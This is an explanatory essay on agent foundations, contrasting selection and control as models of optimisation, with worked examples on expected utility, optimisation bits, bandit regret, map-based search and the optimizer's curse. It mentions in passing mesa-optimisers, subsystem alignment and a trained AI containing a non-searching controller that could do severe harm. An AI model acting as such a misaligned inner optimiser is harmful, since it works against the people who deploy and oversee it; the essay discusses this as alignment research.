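# Selection and control as models of optimisation for agents that are part of their world

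## What optimisers, agents and embeddedness are

An optimiser is anything that pushes the world, or part of it, towards outcomes that rank high on some scale. Selection and control are two models of how this happens. A selection process tries out many options and outputs the best, as when an engineer simulates a thousand bridge designs and builds one of them. A control process gets a single path through the world and has to steer as it goes, like a cyclist in traffic. The distinction belongs to agent foundations, a small field that uses decision theory, logic and computer science to work out what an agent is. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argued that people in the field were using one word for both processes.

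Demski cared about the difference between selection and control because of agents that are physically part of the world they act on. Most of the mathematics of choice describes agents that are separate from the problem they face. That mathematics is still the place to start, since descriptions of both kinds of agent use its vocabulary.

### A walker and an umbrella

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone about to go on a long walk has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. She may end up dry with her hands free, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet, and she prefers these outcomes in that order. This ranking is her objective. She believes that the probability of rain is 0.6 and that, if it rains, she will stay dry only if she has the umbrella with her. These beliefs form her world model, an internal representation she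 can use to predict the results of her actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. Hers might be to take the umbrella whenever the morning forecast gives a chance of rain above one half.

Whether that is a good policy depends on how much she minds each outcome, and the standard way to work this out is expected utility. Each outcome o gets a number U(o), its utility. To score an act A, multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome on the supposition that the agent chooses A, and add up the results:

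EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The agent should then choose the act with the highest score. Suppose that walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10, carrying the umbrella 5 and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Now let the three utilities be 8, 4 and 2. The outcomes are ranked as before, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. She should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half with the first set of utilities, and above two thirds with the second; here it is 0.6. A choice under uncertainty therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which act scores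 highest.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. The theory has four standing difficulties: infinite or unbounded value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. For agents that are part of their world, though, the difficulty is how to interpret the subscript A, which means "on the supposition that she chooses A". Packing an umbrella has no bearing on whether it rains, and in cases like that the main rival interpretations agree. They can differ when the agent's choice is tied to the rest of the world by something other than its effects, for instance because somebody has already predicted it.

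### Counting optimisation in bits

Expected utility scores an act before anyone knows how things will turn out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a number for what an optimiser has achieved afterwards. The measure that Yudkowsky (2008) set out in *Measuring Optimization Power* needs two ingredients: a ranking of outcomes, and a probability for each outcome in the absence of any optimiser. Take the result that actually came about, add up the probabilities of all results at least as good, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

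optimisation power = −log₂ P(a result at least this good, without the optimiser)

If the objective ranks arrangements of ten coins by the number of heads, and somebody has laid all ten heads up, random tossing would match that result once in 1,024 (2^10) tries, so the result counts as 10 bits. With only nine heads up, 11 of the 1,024 arrangements would do at least as well (ten with a single tail and one with none), and the figure drops to about 6.5 bits. Each additional bit halves the probability of doing at least as well by chance, so 20 bits correspond to roughly one chance in a million.

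Yudkowsky's post *Optimization* (2008) uses the Toyota Corolla as an example. A Corolla contains some 10²⁹ atoms, and almost every possible rearrangement of them would not be a car at all. The Corolla is not optimal, since faster, safer and more economical cars are possible. But it is heavily optimised, because its designers had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that make a working car.

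The probabilities come from a baseline of unoptimised behaviour, and a different baseline can give the same result a very different score. The score does not depend on effort. Somebody who tries all 1,024 arrangements of the coins and keeps the best gets the same 10 bits as somebody who turns each coin over once. A commenter on *Optimization* complained that if nobody counts evaluations, time or resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky thought of intelligence as a separate quantity, which one might estimate by dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

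The formula also uses only the ranking of outcomes, so, as in the umbrella example, it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. With three equally likely outcomes, the second best scores about 0.6 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explores ways to include utilities. One candidate measures each utility from that of the worst outcome. This makes the result independent of the utility scale, but the result changes if a much worse outcome with zero probability is added to the list. The post ends without settling on a measure. For agents that must act under uncertainty, Yudkowsky suggested grading the plan instead of the result, by counting how many possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. That requires a utility function and trustworthy probabilities, and a judge who knows less than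 the agent will tend to underrate the agent.

A high score doesn't prove that an optimiser was at work, though Yudkowsky did treat highly optimised events as strong evidence of one. A reader replied with a counterexample. Suppose that any optimiser nearby would have achieved at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against there being an optimiser, even though chance would do so well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right to me as a matter of probability, but it doesn't undermine the measure, because the bits measure how optimised a result is, whatever produced it.

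### Alexei and Emmy

In both the umbrella sum and the coin table, the agent is outside the system it is working on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) asked what happens when the agent is part of that system, and used two characters to explain the difference.

Alexei is playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. To choose, he takes the function from actions to rewards and finds the action with the highest reward, as the walker did with her two scores. Mathematicians write this operation as arg max.

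Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that nothing that happens in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy.

Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is an embedded agent, and four things change for her:

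- She has no well-defined input and output channels, and so no function into which she can feed one action after another. Which action she takes is just another fact about the world. She will only ever take one, and it is unclear what it means for that one to be better than the rest.
- She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts with a large stock of candidate worlds and strikes out those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy has no room for even one fully correct candidate.
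- She can reason about herself and improve herself, which means that she can also damage herself or change her goals by mistake.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and those parts can work at cross purposes.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, typically treat agent and environment as separate entities, as in Alexei's case. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make this observation in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, and instead model the agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation. That computation could be Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that all change by one local rule. However large the machine grows, the world around it has more capacity. If everything outside that affects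 the machine's internal state arrives through its inputs, the machine is equivalent to an ordinary agent facing an environment that it can only partly observe. In this special case the agent has well-defined channels like Alexei's, but an embedded agent is not guaranteed to have them.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's beliefs. Its agents hold hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves, so they have to predict their own actions along with everything else.

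Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four areas but stress that these are aspects of a single problem. Decision theory, in their usage, concerns what it means to choose the best action when the choice is part of the world and the world may also contain copies or reliable predictors of the agent. Embedded world-models concern how to reason with models that fit inside the agent when the true world is not among its hypotheses. Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, possibly its own later self, that will still serve its goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from becoming optimisers that work against the whole.

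### From the bottle cap to the chess program

The standard picture of optimising, arg max over a known function, does not fit Emmy, which raises the question of what it means for her to optimise. This question became pressing in the spring of 2019, when the essay series *Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced the mesa-optimiser, a trained model that is itself an optimiser. The series defines an optimiser strictly, as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser by this definition because it runs no such search, even though people optimised it to keep water in a bottle.

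Demski published his reply within days. He accepted the exclusion of bottle caps but objected that the definition excluded too much else, which he showed with a graded series of examples.

A thermostat uses a sensor, a switch and a correction rule to keep a room within a narrow temperature range that the room would seldom stay in by itself. It never compares two courses of action. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, and achieves a lot in difficult surroundings with no apparent internal representation of a target. A guided missile can also have a simple world model that tracks the position of the object it is chasing. Demski supposed, though he was unsure about real missiles, that it steers by explicit formulae and does no searching. If so, the missile falls outside the strict definition, as the bottle cap does, even though it has a world model and a represented objective. Only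 the chess program clearly meets the definition, because it examines many moves before playing one.

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure classifies the same objects differently because it refers only to results. If a thousand uncapped bottles were turned upside down, hardly any would still hold their water, so against that baseline even the cap scores some bits of optimisation. But the wiki entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, describes an optimisation process as one that moves the world into otherwise improbable states by searching for actions and plans predicted to reach them. The entry's formula for counting bits still doesn't mention search.

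Demski did not think there was one true line to draw on this ladder, though he suspected things become agent-like somewhere below the chess program. He proposed studying selection and control separately. The chess program shows why they are easy to confuse. It plays one real game, in which every move counts, by running a selection process inside a control process.

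## Selection and control as two kinds of process

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski did not formally define either process. He described a typical example of each, simulated annealing for selection and a heat-seeking missile for control, and listed the features that distinguish them. His position is strongest as a claim that these features usually occur together and that people make mistakes when they judge one kind of process by the standards of the other. That claim can hold even if no single feature cleanly separates the two.

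### Annealing and the missile

Simulated annealing is a search method for problems with too many options to check them all. The program starts from some candidate, such as a full set of weights for a neural network, and scores it. It then makes a small random change and scores the result. It keeps every improvement, and it sometimes keeps a change for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck at a candidate that is only better than its close neighbours. The probability of keeping a change that lowers the score by d is e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. The program keeps about 14% of 2-point drops when T is 1, and about one in 3,000 when T is 0.25. After many rounds, it outputs a single set of weights.

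The missile has heat sensors and steerable fins. It makes one flight along one path, and all other paths stay hypothetical, whereas annealing can build and test any set of weights, even if it never has time to test them all. Each set of weights it tests gets its own score, though computing the score may take time. The missile's path can be fully evaluated only once it hits or misses, so until then the missile has to steer by partial evidence from its sensors.

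Order also matters for the missile. If it turns the wrong way, it burns fuel and can no longer reach some points that were in range, whereas a set of weights scores the same whether the program tests it first or last. Bad early candidates don't matter once annealing has produced a good one, but the missile can't discard a bad stretch of flight.

These differences affect how an observer would count bits of optimisation. For annealing the count is simple in principle, because the program contains both the options and the objective. The observer can draw sets of weights at random and see how often they do at least as well as the output. For the missile, the observer has to decide what an unoptimised flight looks like. Suppose a missile with locked fins would hit once in 1,000 launches, and one with randomly twitching fins once in a million. A hit then counts as about 10 bits of optimisation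 against the first baseline and about 20 against the second. The observer also has to decide what the missile's objective is, because a controller need not contain any representation of its objective. Demski concluded that the measurement is fairly objective for selection and very subjective for control.

In a discussion with Davidmanheim, Demski wrote that Yudkowsky's definition still basically made sense, but that the picture behind it, of optimisation as random search, was faulty. That picture is poor even for selection. The simplest selection process is a filter, which accepts some options and rejects the rest, and Demski noted that a filter can't achieve much because it has only one round. Someone who keeps tossing a hundred coins together until they all land heads should expect to need about 10³⁰ tosses. Someone who tosses them once, then turns over one randomly chosen coin at a time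 and keeps the change only if it adds a head, should expect to need about 450 tries.

### Where agency begins on the ladder

The objects in Demski's graded series, from the bottle cap to the chess program, differ in several respects at once:

| | Senses and acts | Represents a target | Has a world model | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | no | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | usually | not needed | no |
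| Plant | yes | not apparently | not apparently | no |
| Guided missile | yes | yes | a simple one | probably not |
| Chess program | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The properties don't follow a neat order, since an ordinary thermostat represents its target and a plant apparently doesn't. Demski pointed out that a thermostat-like device with enough sensors and enough ways of correcting things could still be a controller without any single part representing the target.

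Demski suspected that agency begins somewhere below the chess program, so on his view it doesn't require internal search. The plant is the lowest system he explicitly credited with any agency, calling it "relatively agentic". He gave no test for exactly where agency begins.

Demski suggested that somebody might invent a measure of "control power". It would give a bottle cap a very low score, however well the cap did its job, and a high score to anything that sets up complicated negative feedback, whether or not it uses search. Yudkowsky's measure can't do this, since even the cap scores some bits on it. Demski gave no formula for the new measure.

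He cared about the lower rungs because a trained AI system might contain a powerful controller that runs no search. Such a controller could do severe harm without planning a betrayal, and a definition of optimisers that covers only searchers would exclude it.

### Three candidate definitions

Demski then asked whether any single feature could serve as the definition, starting with perfect feedback. In the textbook picture of search, the program can get an exact score for any option, and the only difficulty is the number of options. This suggests a scale based on how hard it is to score an option. If scoring takes no effort, the program can score every option and output the one with the highest score. As scoring gets harder, the choice of which options to score matters more. Pure control is the far end of the scale, where scoring is impossible. The process then can't filter options at all,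 so it has to output one and try to make it a good one, perhaps using some general information about the objective.

Feedback is often imperfect even in clear cases of selection. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, uses a small random sample of the data to estimate which change to the weights would help, so its feedback is noisy. A chess program can't score a move exactly, because that would mean following every continuation to the end of the game. Instead, it looks some way ahead and relies on rough evaluations of the positions it reaches. Demski considered both to be firmly selection. Conversely, a thermostat with a flawless thermometer is still a controller.

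The next distinction Demski considered was whether choices affect later choices. In selection, testing one option leaves the others unchanged, while in control each move can alter how good the later options are, or whether they exist. Demski argued that simulated annealing still counts as selection because every option remains available, even though the algorithm tests only neighbours of its current candidate.

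A better counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, with unknown odds. Each arm pays out with the same probability however often the gambler has pulled it, so earlier choices don't change the options. Demski still classed the bandit as a control problem, because the gambler really receives each win or loss while learning about the odds.

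That led him to a third candidate, the distinction between offline and online processes. Only the end result of an offline process matters, so a training run may produce rubbish for millions of steps before it produces something good. In an online process each output matters as it comes, which is why a company would hesitate to run stochastic gradient descent on the live code of its website, where performance can drop sharply before it improves. Online processes also have to cope with conditions that change while they run.

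Demski thought this the best definition of the three, and it helped him explain a mismatch in reinforcement learning. Researchers devised the field's methods for agents that learn as they act, but often use them offline to produce an agent for later use. He therefore found it less surprising that black-box optimisation, which tries candidates and compares their scores, had beaten reinforcement learning on some problems. He gave evolution by natural selection as a counterexample to the definition, because he regarded it as obviously a selection process although it looks more online than offline. He also felt that the definition missed a deeper difference of type, closer to the one between a map and its territory.

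### A thousand pulls

The bandit problem is a useful example because the same pulls can count as selection or as control. Suppose a gambler has two arms, one that pays 1 with probability 0.5 and one that pays 1 with probability 0.6, and doesn't know which is which. She has 1,000 pulls and splits them evenly.

Suppose first that the pulls are only a test, after which she recommends one arm. She can expect 250 payoffs from the worse arm and 300 from the better one. The gap has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.25 + 500 × 0.24), or about 15.7. The worse arm comes out ahead only if the gap falls more than about 3.2 standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 0.07% of the time. She therefore recommends the better arm about 99.9% of the time, which is an excellent result for a selection process.

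Now suppose she keeps the winnings. Always pulling the better arm would have paid 600 on average, and the even split pays 550, so her regret, the shortfall from the best available payoff, is 50. She could have done much better by trying each arm 100 times and then staying with whichever was ahead. On average, she loses 10 during the trial. About 8% of the time the worse arm will be ahead, and she loses another 80 by staying with it for the remaining 800 pulls, so her total regret averages about 16. But a recommendation based on that short trial would be wrong about 8% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for one based on the even split.

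Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, studied how far these two goals conflict. They call the expected shortfall of the recommended arm simple regret, and the total shortfall over all the pulls cumulative regret. They prove that if each arm is pulled m times, the chance of recommending an arm that is worse by Δ is at most e^(−mΔ²). Here the bound is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. It is higher than the true probability because it has to hold for any distribution of payoffs between 0 and 1.

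Their main theorem concerns three or more arms that each pay 0 or 1, all with different odds and none certain to pay. Suppose that a strategy keeps its cumulative regret after n pulls below a constant times some function ε(n), whatever the odds. Then there is an ordering of the arms for which

simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D × ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and D is a constant that depends on the odds. The clause about ordering is there because a gambler who always pulls the first arm will sometimes be right by luck. The smaller ε(n) is, the larger the simple regret must be.

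The reason is that low cumulative regret requires the gambler to give up quickly on arms that look poor. The best strategies let cumulative regret grow only like ln n, which means pulling each inferior arm only about ln n times. Sometimes the best arm will have an unlucky start and look inferior. If it pays with probability μ, the chance that it pays nothing in c × ln n pulls is (1 − μ)^(c × ln n), which equals n raised to a fixed negative power. Mistaken recommendations therefore become rarer only at a polynomial rate, whereas they become rarer exponentially if the gambler splits the pulls evenly between the arms.

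This conflict has limits. The theorem doesn't cover the two-armed example, though the sums above show the same tension. The theorem is also about large n. For small and moderate numbers of pulls, Bubeck and his colleagues found in both theory and simulations that strategies designed for low cumulative regret can give better final recommendations than the even split. A good controller is also never useless as a selector. If the gambler picks her recommendation at random, in proportion to how often she pulled each arm, her simple regret equals her cumulative regret divided by n. If her cumulative regret grows like ln n, her simple regret still shrinks towards zero.

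Even so, the theorem supports Demski's claim better than his own examples do. The arms and the odds are the same in both cases, but the best way to pull the arms depends on whether the rewards from those pulls count. For this reason, the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) treats the two goals as fundamentally different and recommends different algorithms for them. Successive Rejects, which is designed for simple regret, works in phases and drops one arm after each. With two arms it has a single phase and is equivalent to the even split.

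Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the choice with medicine and cosmetics. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, each wrong treatment harms a patient, so the aim is to minimise cumulative regret. A company comparing formulas for a face cream tests them before it sells any, so it needs to minimise only the regret of the product it finally sells.

### Two features that come apart

The bandit also raises a difficulty for the idea of two clusters. It resembles annealing in that the options stay the same, and the missile in that every step counts. Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, treats these as separate properties of a decision problem and crosses them, which gives four classes:

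| | Only the final result counts | Every reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| The problem stays the same | stochastic search | bandit |
| The problem depends on a changing state | learning a policy for later use | optimal control |

Annealing belongs in the top left and the missile in the bottom right. A division into selection and control is inadequate because the other two corners contain many processes that people care about, including bandits and most of the training of artificial agents. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) links the columns to different settings, with final rewards typically mattering in a laboratory and cumulative rewards in the field, where people feel the effects of each decision.

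Some teachers present the bandit as a problem with no state. Powell considers this a mistake, because the gambler's beliefs about the arms are a state and every pull changes them. Past pulls don't change how the arms pay out, as Demski said, but they do affect which arm is best to pull next, because they determine what the gambler knows. Whether choices change later choices therefore depends on whether the chooser's knowledge counts as part of the situation.

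### Selection inside control, and control inside selection

Demski expected most interesting systems to combine the two processes. He described the chess program's arrangement, a search inside a controller, as the best known way to build very powerful controllers. Such a program succeeds as a selector if it finds the moves that rank highest by its own model and evaluations, and as a controller if it wins. If it evaluates positions badly, it can be very good at selection and still lose.

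Search can also produce controllers. Engineers who want a neural network to control a robot may train it in a physics simulation, where attempts take few resources, and put only the finished network into the robot. Natural selection, by contrast, tests genomes in the real world, by whether their bearers survive. The robot's training belongs in the bottom left of Powell's grid. There, a learning policy chooses the settings of an implementation policy, which then has to act in changing conditions. The learning policy matters only for the settings it finds. Powell thinks almost all researchers have overlooked that choosing a learning algorithm is itself a sequential decision problem.

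A search can also contain something like a controller. Unless it works through the options blindly, it has to choose which one to evaluate next, and each evaluation uses computing time that can't be recovered. At this level, the task is to find a good option quickly, and there is only one attempt.

Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for cases where each evaluation takes a lot of time or money, involves both selection and control. Suppose an engineer wants to find the strongest alloy and needs a week to test each recipe. She keeps a probability model of how strong every recipe might be, including those she hasn't tried. She uses the model to pick a recipe, tests it, updates the model with the result, and repeats until the money runs out. *MOLTE* (2017), which describes software for comparing such methods, formulates this loop as a control problem in which a policy uses the current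 state of belief to choose the next test, and the result changes that state. Testing a weak alloy carries no penalty in itself, because only the final recommendation counts. But an uninformative test wastes a week, so the engineer has to control how she learns while she selects an alloy.

The engineer could add another level of nesting by searching through possible series of tests for the one she would learn most from. Demski noted that algorithms don't usually include this kind of planning because it takes effort itself, but that it may be worthwhile when evaluations take enough time or resources.

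Confusing the levels can lead to a badly chosen method. The Go program MoGo had a fixed amount of computing time before each move to explore sequences of play. The standard exploration methods used rules designed for low cumulative regret, which treat every bad move in a simulation as a loss to the player. Bubeck and colleagues observed that simulating a bad move takes exactly as much computing time as simulating a good one, and their work on simple regret started from this observation. This is the sort of mistake Demski had in mind, because it applies a standard for control to a selection process. However, such rules can still give the best results with moderate numbers of trials, so using them in a Go program need not be a mistake in practice.

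### Whether natural selection is selection

A reader of *Selection vs Control* checked natural selection against the four features Demski listed for selection processes and found that it had only one. Organisms do get direct feedback, but evolution can produce only small modifications of existing organisms. How well an organism does also depends on what evolution has produced before, because other organisms make up much of its environment. And evolution has no final output, whereas in a selection process only the final output matters.

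The point about small modifications is the weakest, as the reader half conceded, because Demski had already allowed for searches that move in small steps. It still has some force, since a programmer can restart annealing from anywhere, whereas in evolution every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. Evolution's dependence on earlier results and its lack of a final output are stronger objections. In both respects it is closer to the missile than to annealing, and Demski himself had admitted that it looks like an online process.

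Biologists and philosophers of biology define selection without reference to either feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, selection requires a population whose members vary in ways their offspring can inherit, and a struggle for existence that favours some variants over others. *Multiply concurrent replication* (Hull and Glenn, 2005) defines selection as repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction causes some variants to be copied more than others. Biological evolution and the immune system's response to foreign substances fit this definition with relatively few problems. Annealing fits less well, since it works on one candidate at a time and has no population. The biological concept overlaps with Demski's, but their clearest examples differ.

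*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) instead distinguishes behaviour that predictions guide towards an outcome from behaviour that exists because some process selected for the outcome. It classes evolution and gradient descent as selective and tree search as predictive, which separates processes that Demski grouped together. The post draws this distinction because the products of selective processes tend to work badly in unfamiliar conditions. Evolution favoured human drives that led to reproduction, for example, but people with those drives now use contraceptives. Evolution clearly counts as selective, but commenters disagreed about gradient descent. One objected that it has no pool of candidates to accept or reject. Another replied that one could regard all the possible small steps as competitors, with the local slope determining the winner. That reply stretches the idea of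 competition a long way, because gradient descent computes a direction and never tries the steps it doesn't take.

The objection about natural selection succeeds against Demski's list but only partly against his classification. Evolution does test huge numbers of real variants, which succeed or fail, and a missile does nothing comparable. If selection also requires that only the final output counts, evolution in the wild doesn't qualify, but much the same mechanism does when a programmer runs it on a computer, scores each generation by a fixed rule and keeps only the winner.

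## Searching in a model and searching in the world

When evolution is run on a computer instead of in the wild, the variants exist in a model of the world rather than in the world itself. In June 2021 the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that people who contrast selection with control are usually trying to describe this difference. He used the term search-in-map for cases like a route planner comparing routes on a stored map, and search-in-territory for cases like a thermostat acting on the room itself. Demski had come close to this in *Selection vs Control* when he compared the distinction to the one between a map and its territory, and Wentworth developed that remark into a general division.

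### One pile of rocks, two searches

In his example, someone wants to find the heaviest rock in a pile that is no heavier than a reference weight. With a balance scale, she can compare each rock with the reference, discard it if it is heavier, and otherwise compare it with the best rock so far and keep the heavier of the two. Or she can weigh every rock on a scale that gives a number, type the masses into a spreadsheet, and run the same algorithm on the numbers. She then has to find the actual rock, which may be difficult if she didn't label them. Only the algorithm's inputs differ between the two cases, so on this view a search algorithm and a controller need not be different kinds of procedure.

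An advantage of the spreadsheet is that she can fill it in before she has the reference weight, or even before she knows the task. She can sort and index it, and later use it to find the heaviest rock or a set of rocks that add up to a given total. Wentworth compares a map to a capital investment. Someone who needs one short route may do best to measure a few paths on the ground, but a street map serves thousands of people making different journeys.

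In the rock example, building a model first can save effort by the third search. Suppose there are 100 rocks and only a balance to weigh them with. Searching in the world takes up to 199 weighings, all of which have to be repeated for each new reference weight. Making a written list of the rocks in order of mass takes up to 573 weighings if each new rock is placed in the list by repeated halving. Each reference weight then takes at most 7 more. For one reference weight, the list takes more weighings (580 against 199), but for three it takes slightly fewer (594 against 597).

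Trials on a map also take few resources and do no damage. A route planner can try a thousand routes before anyone starts the car. David Manheim thought Wentworth had neglected the resources and damage involved in each trial, which Manheim considered a key feature. He also pointed out that most optimisation alternates between the model and the world. Rocket engineers, for example, simulate a design, build and test it, correct the simulation and try again.

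But a map takes work to build and creates new chances for error. The scale may drift while she weighs the rocks, the figures may be too coarse, the file may be corrupted, or she may pick up the wrong rock. The search with the balance relies only on the balance. A commenter added that the map-maker has to guess what information she will need. A spreadsheet of masses won't help if she is next asked for the most beautiful rock.

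Wentworth's main argument for his division is that counterfactuals always exist in a model. The paths a missile might have flown exist only in somebody's description of it, which explains why Demski found the missile's bits of optimisation so hard to count. Even for evolution, where DNA sequences look like a natural list of options, only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences has ever existed.

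The distinction between searching in a model and searching in the world holds even for an embedded agent, whose maps are all physical parts of its world. One reader doubted that the distinction was real, since a map is a physical object in the territory too. The spreadsheet is a physical object, but it can contain the wrong mass for a rock, whereas the balance responds to the rock's actual mass.

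The thermostat is a harder case. Another commenter borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that a thermostat's goal is extremely abstract. The device has two states, in effect prefers one, and has one action for getting there. It would do the same job if it were connected to the water level in a tub or the speed of a car. The commenter concluded that a thermostat searches in a map that leaves out almost everything. The argument shows that a thermostat may contain a map, if "too cold" and "warm enough" count as one. It is much weaker as evidence of search, because the device never compares two actions on that map.

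### Why the best estimate disappoints

Errors in a model do more harm than their average size suggests, because a search tends to pick options that the model overestimates. Suppose that ten options are all truly worth 0, and that the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the expected value of the highest of the ten is about 1.54. With two options it would be 0.56, and with twenty 1.87. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it doesn't depend on the normal distribution.

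Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate W and the truly best option B. Then

estimate(W) − true(W) ≥ estimate(W) − true(B) ≥ estimate(B) − true(B)

The first step holds because W's true value is no higher than B's, and the second because W has the higher estimate. Nobody chose B for its estimate, so the last difference averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The expected disappointment with W is therefore never negative.

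Disappointment is different from loss, though. Someone who picks among ten worthless options loses nothing, whichever she picks. But she is mistaken about what she has, which matters if she pays for it or turns down something else because of the estimate. With two options whose true values differ by Δ, and the same errors as before, the expected disappointment is 0.56 × e^(−Δ²/4). At a gap of 1, it is 0.44, and she picks the worse option about 24% of the time, for an average loss of 0.24. At a gap of 3, the disappointment is 0.06 and the loss about 0.05. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) withdrew their original figures for three options, which came from a faulty simulation, but confirmed that disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart.

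It also matters whether the errors are shared. Take two equally good options, each of whose estimates is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be too high 75% of the time, and on average the winner will look 0.5 better than it is. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the average overestimate is zero. Similarly, a scale that reads five grams heavy doesn't harm the search for a rock if the reference weight is measured on the same scale. A scale that drifts during the weighing does harm the search, because its error differs from rock to rock.

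A search in the world can also be misled by luck. A gambler who tries two slot machines and stays with whichever is ahead will tend to overrate it. But each further pull gives her new evidence, while a program that consults a mistyped mass gets the same wrong value every time. One new measurement can be enough to find the mistake. Weighing the winning rock again, with an error independent of the first, gives an unbiased figure because the new measurement played no part in the choice.

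Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates sceptically from the start. Suppose the true values across the options have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same standard deviation as the errors. By Bayes' rule, we should then halve every estimate. With ten options, the winning estimate will average 2.18 and its true value 1.09, so halving removes the bias exactly. Halving every estimate doesn't change the ranking, but the ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others, because noisier estimates shrink more. An estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2, so the second option is the better choice.

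Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these probabilities. He suggests instead fixing the least acceptable result and choosing the option that would still reach it under the largest errors. For a single option, this robustness is (estimate − required value) / error scale. If the required value is 0.5, the first option above scores 1.25 and the second 2, so the second is safer. If the required value is 1.4, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first is safer. This method needs no prior probabilities, but it still needs a scale for the errors, and its answer depends on the required value.

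Planning several steps ahead makes the bias larger. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a paper on decision trees, which are diagrams that branch at every choice. Taking the best estimate at each branching point systematically overrates the whole tree. If a planner has ten first moves with ten follow-ups each, all worth 0 and all estimated with the same independent errors as before, the best plan will appear to be worth about 2.5. A chess program is partly protected because it also assumes that its opponent will choose the replies that look worst for the program, which pushes the estimates down.

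Rare, large errors can make a more thorough search worse than a less thorough one. In the halving example, where values and errors are normally distributed, searching harder still helps, since the winner's average true value rises from 1.09 with ten options to 1.77 with a hundred. Suppose, though, that one spreadsheet entry in a thousand also contains a slip that adds 100 to the estimate. An option with such a slip always beats those without one, but its true value is usually unremarkable. The winner's true value still averages about 1.08 with ten options and about 1.6 with a hundred. With a thousand it falls to about 1.0, because there is a 63% chance that the list contains at least one slip.

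### How far feedback protects a controller

Manheim took up these failures in 2019, in a series of posts on over-optimisation in selection and control. He started from Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. In one form, the optimizer's curse, choosing for a high score also chooses for error. In a second form, the search reaches extreme options where the model no longer holds. Engineers who keep removing weight from a rocket to save money may create a structural weakness that their model doesn't include. In a third, causal form, optimising breaks the relation it relied on. For example, somebody moves a cup closer to a wall to catch more water, and breaks it against the wall.

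Manheim thought that choosing options because of errors in their scores, and choosing extreme options, were especially dangerous for selection, while causal failures were more often critical for control. A route that swings a rocket close round the sun might score very well in a program that measures fuel use, though it would kill the crew. The guidance system in flight doesn't evaluate such routes, because the designers have already given it a path to follow. But it can't undo a bad move the way a designer can discard a bad simulation, because it can test a state only by entering it. Manheim acknowledged that the boundary between selection and control isn't sharp. Selection can also change its own conditions, as when engineers test so many rockets that the debris may endanger later tests.

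Demski first responded that Goodhart's law should apply mainly to selection. A selection process uses a score and has a true goal that it can't access, so the two can be compared. A controller may contain no score, and an observer who infers its goal from where it steers can't then find that it steered towards the wrong one. If the controller does contain a model and a plan, the failure occurs in the search inside it. Demski soon withdrew part of this and said only that applying the categories to controllers was more complex. His first response seems too strong for ordinary machines, whose owners can say what they wanted from them.

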